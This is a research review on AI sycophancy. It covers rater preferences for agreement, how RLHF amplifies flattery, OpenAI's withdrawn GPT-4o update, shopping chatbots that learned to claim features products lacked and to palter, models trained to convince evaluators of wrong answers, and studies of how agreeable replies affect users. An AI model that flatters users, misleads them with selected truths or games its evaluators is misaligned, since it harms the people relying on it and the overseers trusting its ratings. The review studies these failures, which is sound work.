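An answer that agrees with the user may be agreeing with a correct view. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether users' claims were valid and how much each answer agreed with them. The model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judges' about 92% of the time.

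They studied HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. For each, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one. On Arena, for example, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining 51.8%.

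| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the margin by which agreement was preferred was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid claims about morals and relationships. Part of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right, so approval is better evidence of accuracy than the overall margin suggests.

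Arena's voters, by contrast, preferred the more agreeable answer far more often than the less agreeable one when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The margin on Arena also rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

One possible explanation is that Arena's voters bring their own requests, including some about their own quarrels. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment's participants took part in a study of diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these arrangements lead people to judge differently, although the datasets also contain different questions and answers. If personal involvement is the reason, a company's actual users, whose approval matters most to it, may be worse judges of some answers than strangers would be.

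Collecting more votes helps with careless raters but not with biased ones. If most raters lean even slightly towards the flattering answer, more votes only make its majority look more convincing.

### When agreement lowers trust

People don't always reward agreement. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone gave an initial answer, consulted the chatbot on the first question, and could choose whether to consult it on the other two.

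Of the 50 people with the standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. In a questionnaire, participants' trust rose after they used the standard version and fell after they used the sycophantic one.

Carro acknowledges that participants quickly noticed this sort of sycophancy because it was blatant, with the chatbot endorsing every guess. Carro told half of each group the correct answers as they went along. On the questionnaire, the fall in trust was statistically significant only among people who had seen those answers, although the others often said that the chatbot was unreliable. Carro excluded 70 people because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers, so the results come from a selected group.

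Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested subtler agreement. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced overview. The chatbot then either moved towards the person's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented them or used a neutral, professional tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

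| | Moved towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also paid compliments but more authentic when its tone was neutral, and trust followed the same pattern. Yuan Sun, quoted in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), says people can often recognise excessive flattery, but quiet changes of opinion are much harder to detect.

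These differences are modest, about half a point or less, and the participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The result therefore needs repeating with a stronger contrast. If it holds, it would explain why Carro's participants lost trust in a sycophantic chatbot while Naveed and Fain's did not. Carro's chatbot agreed with guesses about facts so readily that people became suspicious, but a chatbot that agrees with someone's view on plastics may just seem sensible.

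Of the two neutral chatbots, the one that agreed with users was also the more misleading. Its instructions were to stress the benefits of driverless cars to supporters and the risks to sceptics, so each group heard a one-sided case from a chatbot that sounded impartial. User ratings may reveal that a chatbot flatters people but not that it leaves out evidence against their views.

### What people use and what they say they want

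People may use something for reasons that have nothing to do with its accuracy, so engagement isn't necessarily a better guide to accuracy than their opinions, even though it measures what they do. In Carro's experiment, 16 people who never saw the correct answers followed the sycophantic chatbot on all three questions, but 15 of them then said that its responses weren't reliable or accurate. A log of their behaviour would have recorded that they followed the chatbot but not that they doubted it. They couldn't consult anything else, and a fixed payment gave them a reason to finish quickly.

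Different measures of engagement can also disagree. Hall and Hart's participants wrote more to the challenging chatbot but were keener to return to the affirming one. A company would therefore prefer the challenging chatbot if it tracked message length, but probably the affirming one if it tracked return visits. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the number of exchanges, which averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 per policy discussion for all four chatbots. However, they had asked people for at least four exchanges and suggested stopping after six or seven, so these counts are little evidence of how long people would have talked by choice.

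People's choices can also differ from their ratings. *The AI empathy paradox* describes four studies by Joshua Wenger's team in which people could receive an empathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but when they read the replies, they rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Neither the choices nor the ratings would show whether the replies contained good advice.

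What people say they want from AI may not match how they rate it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet their own participants, a different group, were least satisfied with the chatbot that did most to protect the truth under pressure. These participants couldn't see how the chatbots performed on the tests, and people can want a truthful assistant but fail to recognise one.

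Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports Myra Cheng's finding that people preferred an AI that affirmed them. Cheng and her co-authors warn that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement". Most of the evidence on whether people return to a chatbot, including Hall and Hart's, concerns what they intend to do after one conversation. Actual return visits could be more informative, because people decide whether to come back after they have had time to discover mistakes. A programmer whose code keeps breaking may switch to another assistant. But users who never discover a mistake won't leave because of it, and those whose problem is solved may not need to come back.

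### When users can check the answer

User approval is good evidence of accuracy when people check the result before they rate it. For example, suppose half of an assistant's programs work, and users who run them approve of 95% of the working ones and 10% of the broken ones. A program with a thumbs-up then has about a 90% chance of working. Approval is also good evidence for a formula that someone has tried in their spreadsheet or directions they have followed. But the rating covers only what the user tested. A program for a bakery's accounts might run smoothly and apply the wrong tax rate, and a user who only looked for error messages would approve of it.

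Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they could search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the answer itself. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches didn't.

Other experiments show that a person's acceptance of an answer may be weak evidence that it is correct. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes a report on 1,372 people who accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Even if they had accepted all the correct reasoning, and half of an AI's answers were correct, their acceptance of an answer would raise the chance that it was correct from 50% to only about 58%. Accepting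 an answer isn't the same as rating it highly, but people who haven't noticed an error can't mark an answer down for it.

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers rated one chatbot much lower once they learned whether their purchase met their needs. Immediate ratings are therefore poor evidence about advice whose results come later.

They are also poor evidence when the user does not know enough to judge an answer, as with the harder misconceptions, or wants one answer to be true. A question about an illness or a quarrel with a partner can involve all these difficulties at once.

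One thumbs-up can also cover several claims, such as a sum the baker has checked and a sales forecast the baker can only hope is true.

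## What happens when a model is trained on approval

When user ratings slightly favour agreeable answers, a company that only reads the ratings gets slightly misleading figures. If it trains a model on them, that bias can come to determine almost every answer, because training keeps making higher-scoring answers more common.

### How 55% of the votes can become 96% of the answers

In the last step of RLHF, developers want the assistant to earn high rewards without straying too far from the model it started as. A model that strays too far can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective is therefore to maximise:

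Average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the average, over the assistant's answers, of ln(new probability / old probability). The number β sets how strongly training penalises this distance. A small β lets training move the model further from the old one to increase reward.

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That means reward − β ln(new probability / old probability) is the same for every answer, and rearranging gives:

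New probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled until they add up to 1.

Suppose users send a starting model many loss-making bakery plans. It corrects the user 70% of the time and agrees that the plan will work 30% of the time. Raters approve of 60% of the corrections and 80% of the agreeing replies, and the reward is the approval rate. With β = 0.1, the corrections get a weight of 0.7 × exp(6), or about 282, and the agreeing replies get 0.3 × exp(8), or about 894. The share of agreeing replies therefore rises from 30% to 894/1,176, or 76%.

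| β | Agreeing replies | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 66% |
| 1 | 34% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 79% |

Raters liked most of the corrections, but the corrections have almost disappeared in the bottom row. The company would see approval rise by 13 points and could easily conclude that the model had improved.

A standard reward model would learn the same gap of 0.2 if raters picked the agreeing reply over the correction 55% of the time, since ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. A 55% preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to write the agreeing reply 96% of the time.

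Real training only approximates the ideal that the formula describes. The formula also applies to each request separately, so a model can learn to treat people differently. If first-time founders reward praise and accountants reward corrections, and the two groups write differently, the founders will get more praise and the accountants more corrections. A tester who writes like an accountant would see nothing wrong. In 2024 Williams and colleagues demonstrated targeted manipulation in models trained on user feedback.

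### When agreement rises and when it falls

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Under light training, agreement rises exactly when agreement and reward are positively correlated among the answers the starting model already gives:

Change in agreement ≈ (1/β) × covariance of agreement and reward

With only two kinds of reply, the covariance is the share of agreeing replies times the share of corrections times the gap in reward. For the bakery plans, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042. With β = 1, agreement should rise from 30% to about 34.2%. The exact formula gives 34.4%.

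Because the two shares are multiplied, training has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false claims. If the starting model praised only one bad plan in a thousand, even β = 0.05 would raise that to only about 5%. Optimising for approval can make flattery much more common, but it cannot produce an answer that the starting model had no chance of giving.

Harder training can reverse the effect of light training. Suppose all the corrections earn 0.6. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies are clumsy and earn 0.5, but one in ten is very persuasive and earns 1. The agreeing replies average only 0.55, so light training makes them slightly rarer, and a developer who tested the model at that stage would see sycophancy going down. With harder training, at β = 0.1, agreeing replies make up 71% of all replies, and nearly all of them are the persuasive kind.

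Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters whose choices trained the reward model. The gap depends on how strongly raters favour an agreeing reply or a correcting one, as well as how often. Suppose that for nine pairs in ten, raters pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time, but for the tenth they pick the correction 95% of the time. Raters favour the agreeing reply in most pairs, but the average log-odds favour the correction, so a reward model that fits the choices well will also favour the correction on average.

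They suspect, but haven't tested, that the lean is greatest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. This may help explain why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters, who bring their own questions, favoured answers that agreed with the user, even when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

### Testing the prediction on real reward models

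Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?"

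They then had a model write several answers, without further training, and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is:

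λ = β ln(*M*₁/*M*₀), or zero if that is negative

Here *M*₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) among the starting model's agreeing replies, and *M*₀ is the same average among its corrections. For the bakery plans, λ is 0.2, which cancels the raters' lean toward agreement and leaves agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model would have learned from the ratings.

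They haven't yet trained an assistant this way, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing among answers. The penalty doesn't make a model honest, since an assistant that praised 30% of bad plans before training would still praise 30% afterwards. It also needs a detector that recognises agreement even when a reply only hints at it, because training against an imperfect detector encourages the kinds of agreement the detector misses.

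The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. This is easy for trivia with an answer key, but harder for questions like whether someone would succeed as a baker. A developer who could reliably answer such questions would already know much of what it was using approval to estimate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, the longer one on May 2.

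The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in the weight given to thumbs ratings can reverse which response training favours. In an invented example, the main signal scores the correction of a bakery plan 0.1 higher than the praise, while the thumbs signal scores the praise 0.3 higher. If the thumbs count for 20% of the total, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.02. If they count for 30%, it favours the praise by 0.02. With a small β, even a gap of that size can lead to a large difference in how often the model gives each response.

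OpenAI's checks didn't stop the sycophantic model from launching. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the favourable test and trial results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

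By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give its testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its shorter explanation, from April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This change should help with advice that users come to regret, but not with mistakes that nobody discovers.

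### Return visits

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds details that neither explanation mentions. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, the users who tried these preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

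The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. Users soon posted examples, such as ChatGPT's response that a mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

On this account, the company trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then chose which model to release partly by how often users came back. Both steps favour what users like. Picking the most popular of several versions works much like picking the highest-scoring of several answers, so a company can select for flattery even if it never trains on engagement.

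The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A milder form of the April update's sycophancy therefore remained ChatGPT's default for months, until OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating.

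The pressure to please users returned. In October 2025, the month Altman denied "usage-maxxing", the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that these signals include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and that relying on it had significantly increased daily use. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects. OpenAI argues for watching return visits because people come back to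 what is useful, but it withdrew HH within days even though HH drew people back more than its rivals did.

### Chatbots trained to satisfy shoppers

The GPT-4o episode involved many changes at once, so it can't show the effect of training on approval alone. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolate that effect better in *Machine Bullshit*. They compared each chatbot from their shopping experiment with its original version. The chatbots were two small models from Meta's Llama family that they had trained on customers' immediate satisfaction.

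In 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. Its information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. A separate language model then read the chatbot's reply and recorded what it had claimed. For Llama-3-8b, the newer of the two models, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

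| What the chatbot's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot recommended the feature about as often when it had no information as it previously had when the feature was present.

The chatbot might have lost track of the facts, or it might have kept track and stopped reporting them. To find out which, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same products and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

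Bullshit index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

An honest model scores near 0 on the index because its claims follow its beliefs, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A score near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. This matches Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had become less committed to telling customers what it knew, but not much more confused about the products. These probabilities show that the model could still give better answers than it gave to customers, though philosophers might hesitate to call the probabilities beliefs.

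Training also increased *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks is paltering. A fact-checker who marked each sentence true or false would miss it. Paltering became the most damaging kind of misleading language that the researchers studied. Before training, a reply that contained it was associated with a drop of 0.49 in how well the customer did, on the scale where buying nothing scored 0. After training, the drop was 0.89.

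Meanwhile, more than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

These experiments probably exaggerate what happens in commercial products. The models are small and old, and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction, without the other signals a developer would normally include. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, in which assistants played roles from car dealer to health consultant, the same training increased each kind of misleading language by only about 8% to 10%. The labels are also uncertain, because people who judged the replies rarely agreed closely about which were misleading, though the language model that did the labelling matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

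### Evaluators who were easier to fool

Training on approval can also make approval less informative. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's answers to difficult reading questions and its solutions to programming problems, before and after standard RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing people it was right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

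Training made persuasive wrong answers more common because they earned more reward than unpersuasive ones, though nobody had designed the models to deceive. This is like the case of the rare, brilliant flattery, except that the judges here were human. Wen and colleagues also tried probing, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probing can detect models deliberately built to mislead, but it didn't work on these models.

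If evaluators accept more errors after each round of training, their ratings become worse evidence of accuracy just when the developer wants to know whether the training worked. In the earlier example, an assistant is right half the time, and its users approve of 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers from 30% to 50%, the overall approval rate rises from 60% to 70%, but the chance that an approved answer is right falls from 75% to 64%.

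The models in this experiment are long out of date, and developers now train on many programming tasks by running the code, so a persuasive explanation is not rewarded if the program fails. The original worry applies most to work that no program can check. Later research has explained most of the mechanism. Liang and colleagues showed a year later that a model's claims can differ from its own estimates, and Shapira and colleagues explained when optimisation selects for this sort of answer.

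### What feedback training gets right

Training can amplify a slight preference for accuracy in the same way that it amplifies one for flattery. If raters choose the correction of a bakery plan over the praise 55% of the time, training with β = 0.05 raises the share of corrections from 70% to 99%. Raters only have to be right slightly more often than wrong, provided that their mistakes on the same sort of question don't all lean the same way.

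There is evidence that approval often favours truthful answers. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured correcting the user on most of the questions they tested, and that optimising for it reduced sycophancy on those questions. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that truthfulness made an answer more likely to win a comparison. In the shopping experiment, feedback given with hindsight made a chatbot more truthful, so the problem there was the timing of the feedback.

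In its post-mortem, OpenAI blames thumbs-up and thumbs-down data but also describes it as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Training a model without any such signal might leave problems that only its users can point out, such as overly long answers or misunderstood requests.

This is a good reason to keep human feedback, but it doesn't settle how a developer should use it. An average over all questions can hide the minority of questions where the reward favours agreement, and optimisation acts on each question separately. A model can therefore become more accurate overall while becoming more sycophantic on topics its users feel strongly about.

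### Sycophancy without approval training

Training a model to sound warmer can make it sycophantic, even when no one is asked which answers they prefer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the warmer replies.

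The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The warm models had higher error rates than the originals, and the size of the gap depended on what the user said. It was 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The warm models were therefore least reliable for unhappy or mistaken users, who particularly need reliable answers.

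The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, but allowing for length barely changed the result. They did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge, so the training hadn't damaged their abilities across the board. The strongest evidence came from training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

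Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection from people, who often soften the truth or tell white lies to be kind. A model that learns to sound like a sympathetic friend may also learn to avoid contradicting anyone, as sympathetic friends often do. The models could already have learned the connection from raters who reward warmth over correctness, since all five models had some form of assistant training before the experiment. The study therefore shows that a developer can increase sycophancy without new preference data, but it doesn't rule out that human preferences played a part.

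Training a model only for warmth doesn't reliably produce replies that are both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Nobody yet knows how well either approach would work.

OpenAI has also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory generally does so. Removing thumbs-up data from training would leave all of these causes in place.

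### How sycophantic current models are

Developers now publish sycophancy results when they release models, and the results have improved. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. Each company chooses its own tests, so these figures are more useful for tracking one company's progress than for comparing companies.

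In *Pander Score*, an independent comparison published in August 2026, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt tested 18 models on 349 claims about the world. They wrote requests that implied different degrees of belief in each claim but offered no new evidence for it, and had language models estimate how much support each reply expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's support against the user's apparent belief, both measured in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's.

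The researchers used two kinds of request. In conversational requests, the user generally wanted an answer to a question. In the others, the user set a task premised on the claim, and the score counts only tasks where the claim's truth matters.

| Model | In conversation | When given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
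| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

When a user seems undecided about a claim, a model might give it even odds. If the user instead seems 90% sure of the claim, the model will sound about 54% sure if its score is 7, about 65% if its score is 28, and about 82% if its score is 70, even though it has learned nothing new about the claim.

The low conversational scores show that a widely used assistant doesn't have to echo its users' opinions. They don't show which part of a model's training caused them, because the companies' methods differ in many ways. A low score isn't always good, since a model that never changed its position for any reason would score 0. The test also covers only single exchanges in English, so it can't detect a model that gives in only after repeated objections. The exact scores depend on which language model does the judging, especially for tasks, but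 the rankings hardly change.

All 18 models deferred more when given a task than in conversation. One request for the text of a sign included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 wrote the sign with that figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote it with the figure corrected to the range that published research supports. The same problem can arise when someone asks an assistant to write a loan application for a bakery and mentions in passing that the shop will make a profit. A model that would have pointed out the $1,500 monthly loss if asked about the plan may put the profit in the application without comment.

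## What agreeable answers do to the people who receive them

One defence of agreeable answers is that they do people good even when the evidence doesn't support them. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may sleep better after hearing that they did nothing wrong. Researchers have tested how such answers affect people's judgment, relationships and mood. The results depend heavily on what each experiment compared the agreeable answers with.

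### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered, and counted how often replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. They also used 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly in a dispute and the forum decided that they had. A third set had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

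The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the figure is a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper lists rates of 77% to 94% for the models, averaging about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 points, and the models were more than twice as likely as people to endorse what someone had done. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misreads the figure as meaning that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to affirm your view.

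The models sided with the poster on 51% of the forum posts, against 0% for the forum, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The headline figure is presumably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49. The figures for advice and harmful acts leave out the majority of replies, which took no clear side.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect the people who get them. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on scales from one to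 seven. The table gives the average rating after an agreeable reply minus the average after a critical one.

| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. These judgments did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it, although they trusted the supposed human more.

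Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", believing they had got the outside opinion they wanted, although it had only been told to back them.

### A chatbot that takes no side

These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as agreement. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of a chatbot that took the user's side and one that condemned the user, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

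In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, and each chatbot's verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything, so neither verdict had any warrant. Some of the people who decided to apologise after talking to the critical chatbot may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of damage to people's judgment, because the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that the poster was wrong.

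Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, did build a neutral chatbot for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. It set out several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second pass removed any remaining affirming language. In the study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or an agreeable one. After one conversation, people who had used the agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as thinking you were right, so this result and the one in the *Science* paper can both be true. But together they suggest that some of the gap in the *Science* paper came from the chatbot that told people off.

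### True examples that mislead

An assistant can also make someone overconfident without flattering them or saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them, which in this version is that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". If the assistant then offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, the example is correct, but it fits both rules and so can't expose the mistake.

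Worse, a careful reasoner may take the example as strong support for the narrow rule. If the numbers run up to 100, there are 125,000 ways to pick three even numbers in order, allowing repeats, and only 48 of them go up by two each time. A randomly drawn example like 8, 10, 12 would therefore be about 2,600 times more likely under the narrow rule than under the broad one, so a participant who assumes a random draw should become almost certain of the narrow rule. But if the assistant picked the example because it fitted the participant's guess, they would have seen something like it whichever rule was true, so it gives them no evidence for either.

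Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. When an assistant picks evidence to suit each person's hypothesis, and people assume it is a fair sample, each person grows more certain while the group gets no closer to the truth. If 30% of people start with the right hypothesis, about 30% end up sure of it and the rest end up sure of a wrong one.

They then gave the puzzle to 557 people. Each person saw three sequences, guessed the rule after each one and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions for different groups.

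| How the assistant chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (the default assistant) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default assistant found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet they became more confident. Seven in ten people in the random group still missed the rule, but most had stopped trusting their guess, which was the right response to what they had seen.

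A fifth group used an assistant instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The group with the default assistant did no better, so praise probably wasn't the problem. The default assistant's answers may not have come from a tendency to please users. Batista and Griffiths suggest, among other explanations, that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to check it and so look for examples that fit.

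Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. The difference in how often people found the rule between those shown examples that fitted their guess and those shown examples that contradicted it could have been chance. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. People also don't care much about a number puzzle, whereas a baker who asks whether people want sourdough does care about the answer. Five true stories about sourdough bakeries that thrived would still mislead the baker in the same way if the assistant had left out the ones that closed.

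### Political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for opinions that people hold more strongly. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed one of four political topics with chatbots built on four models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

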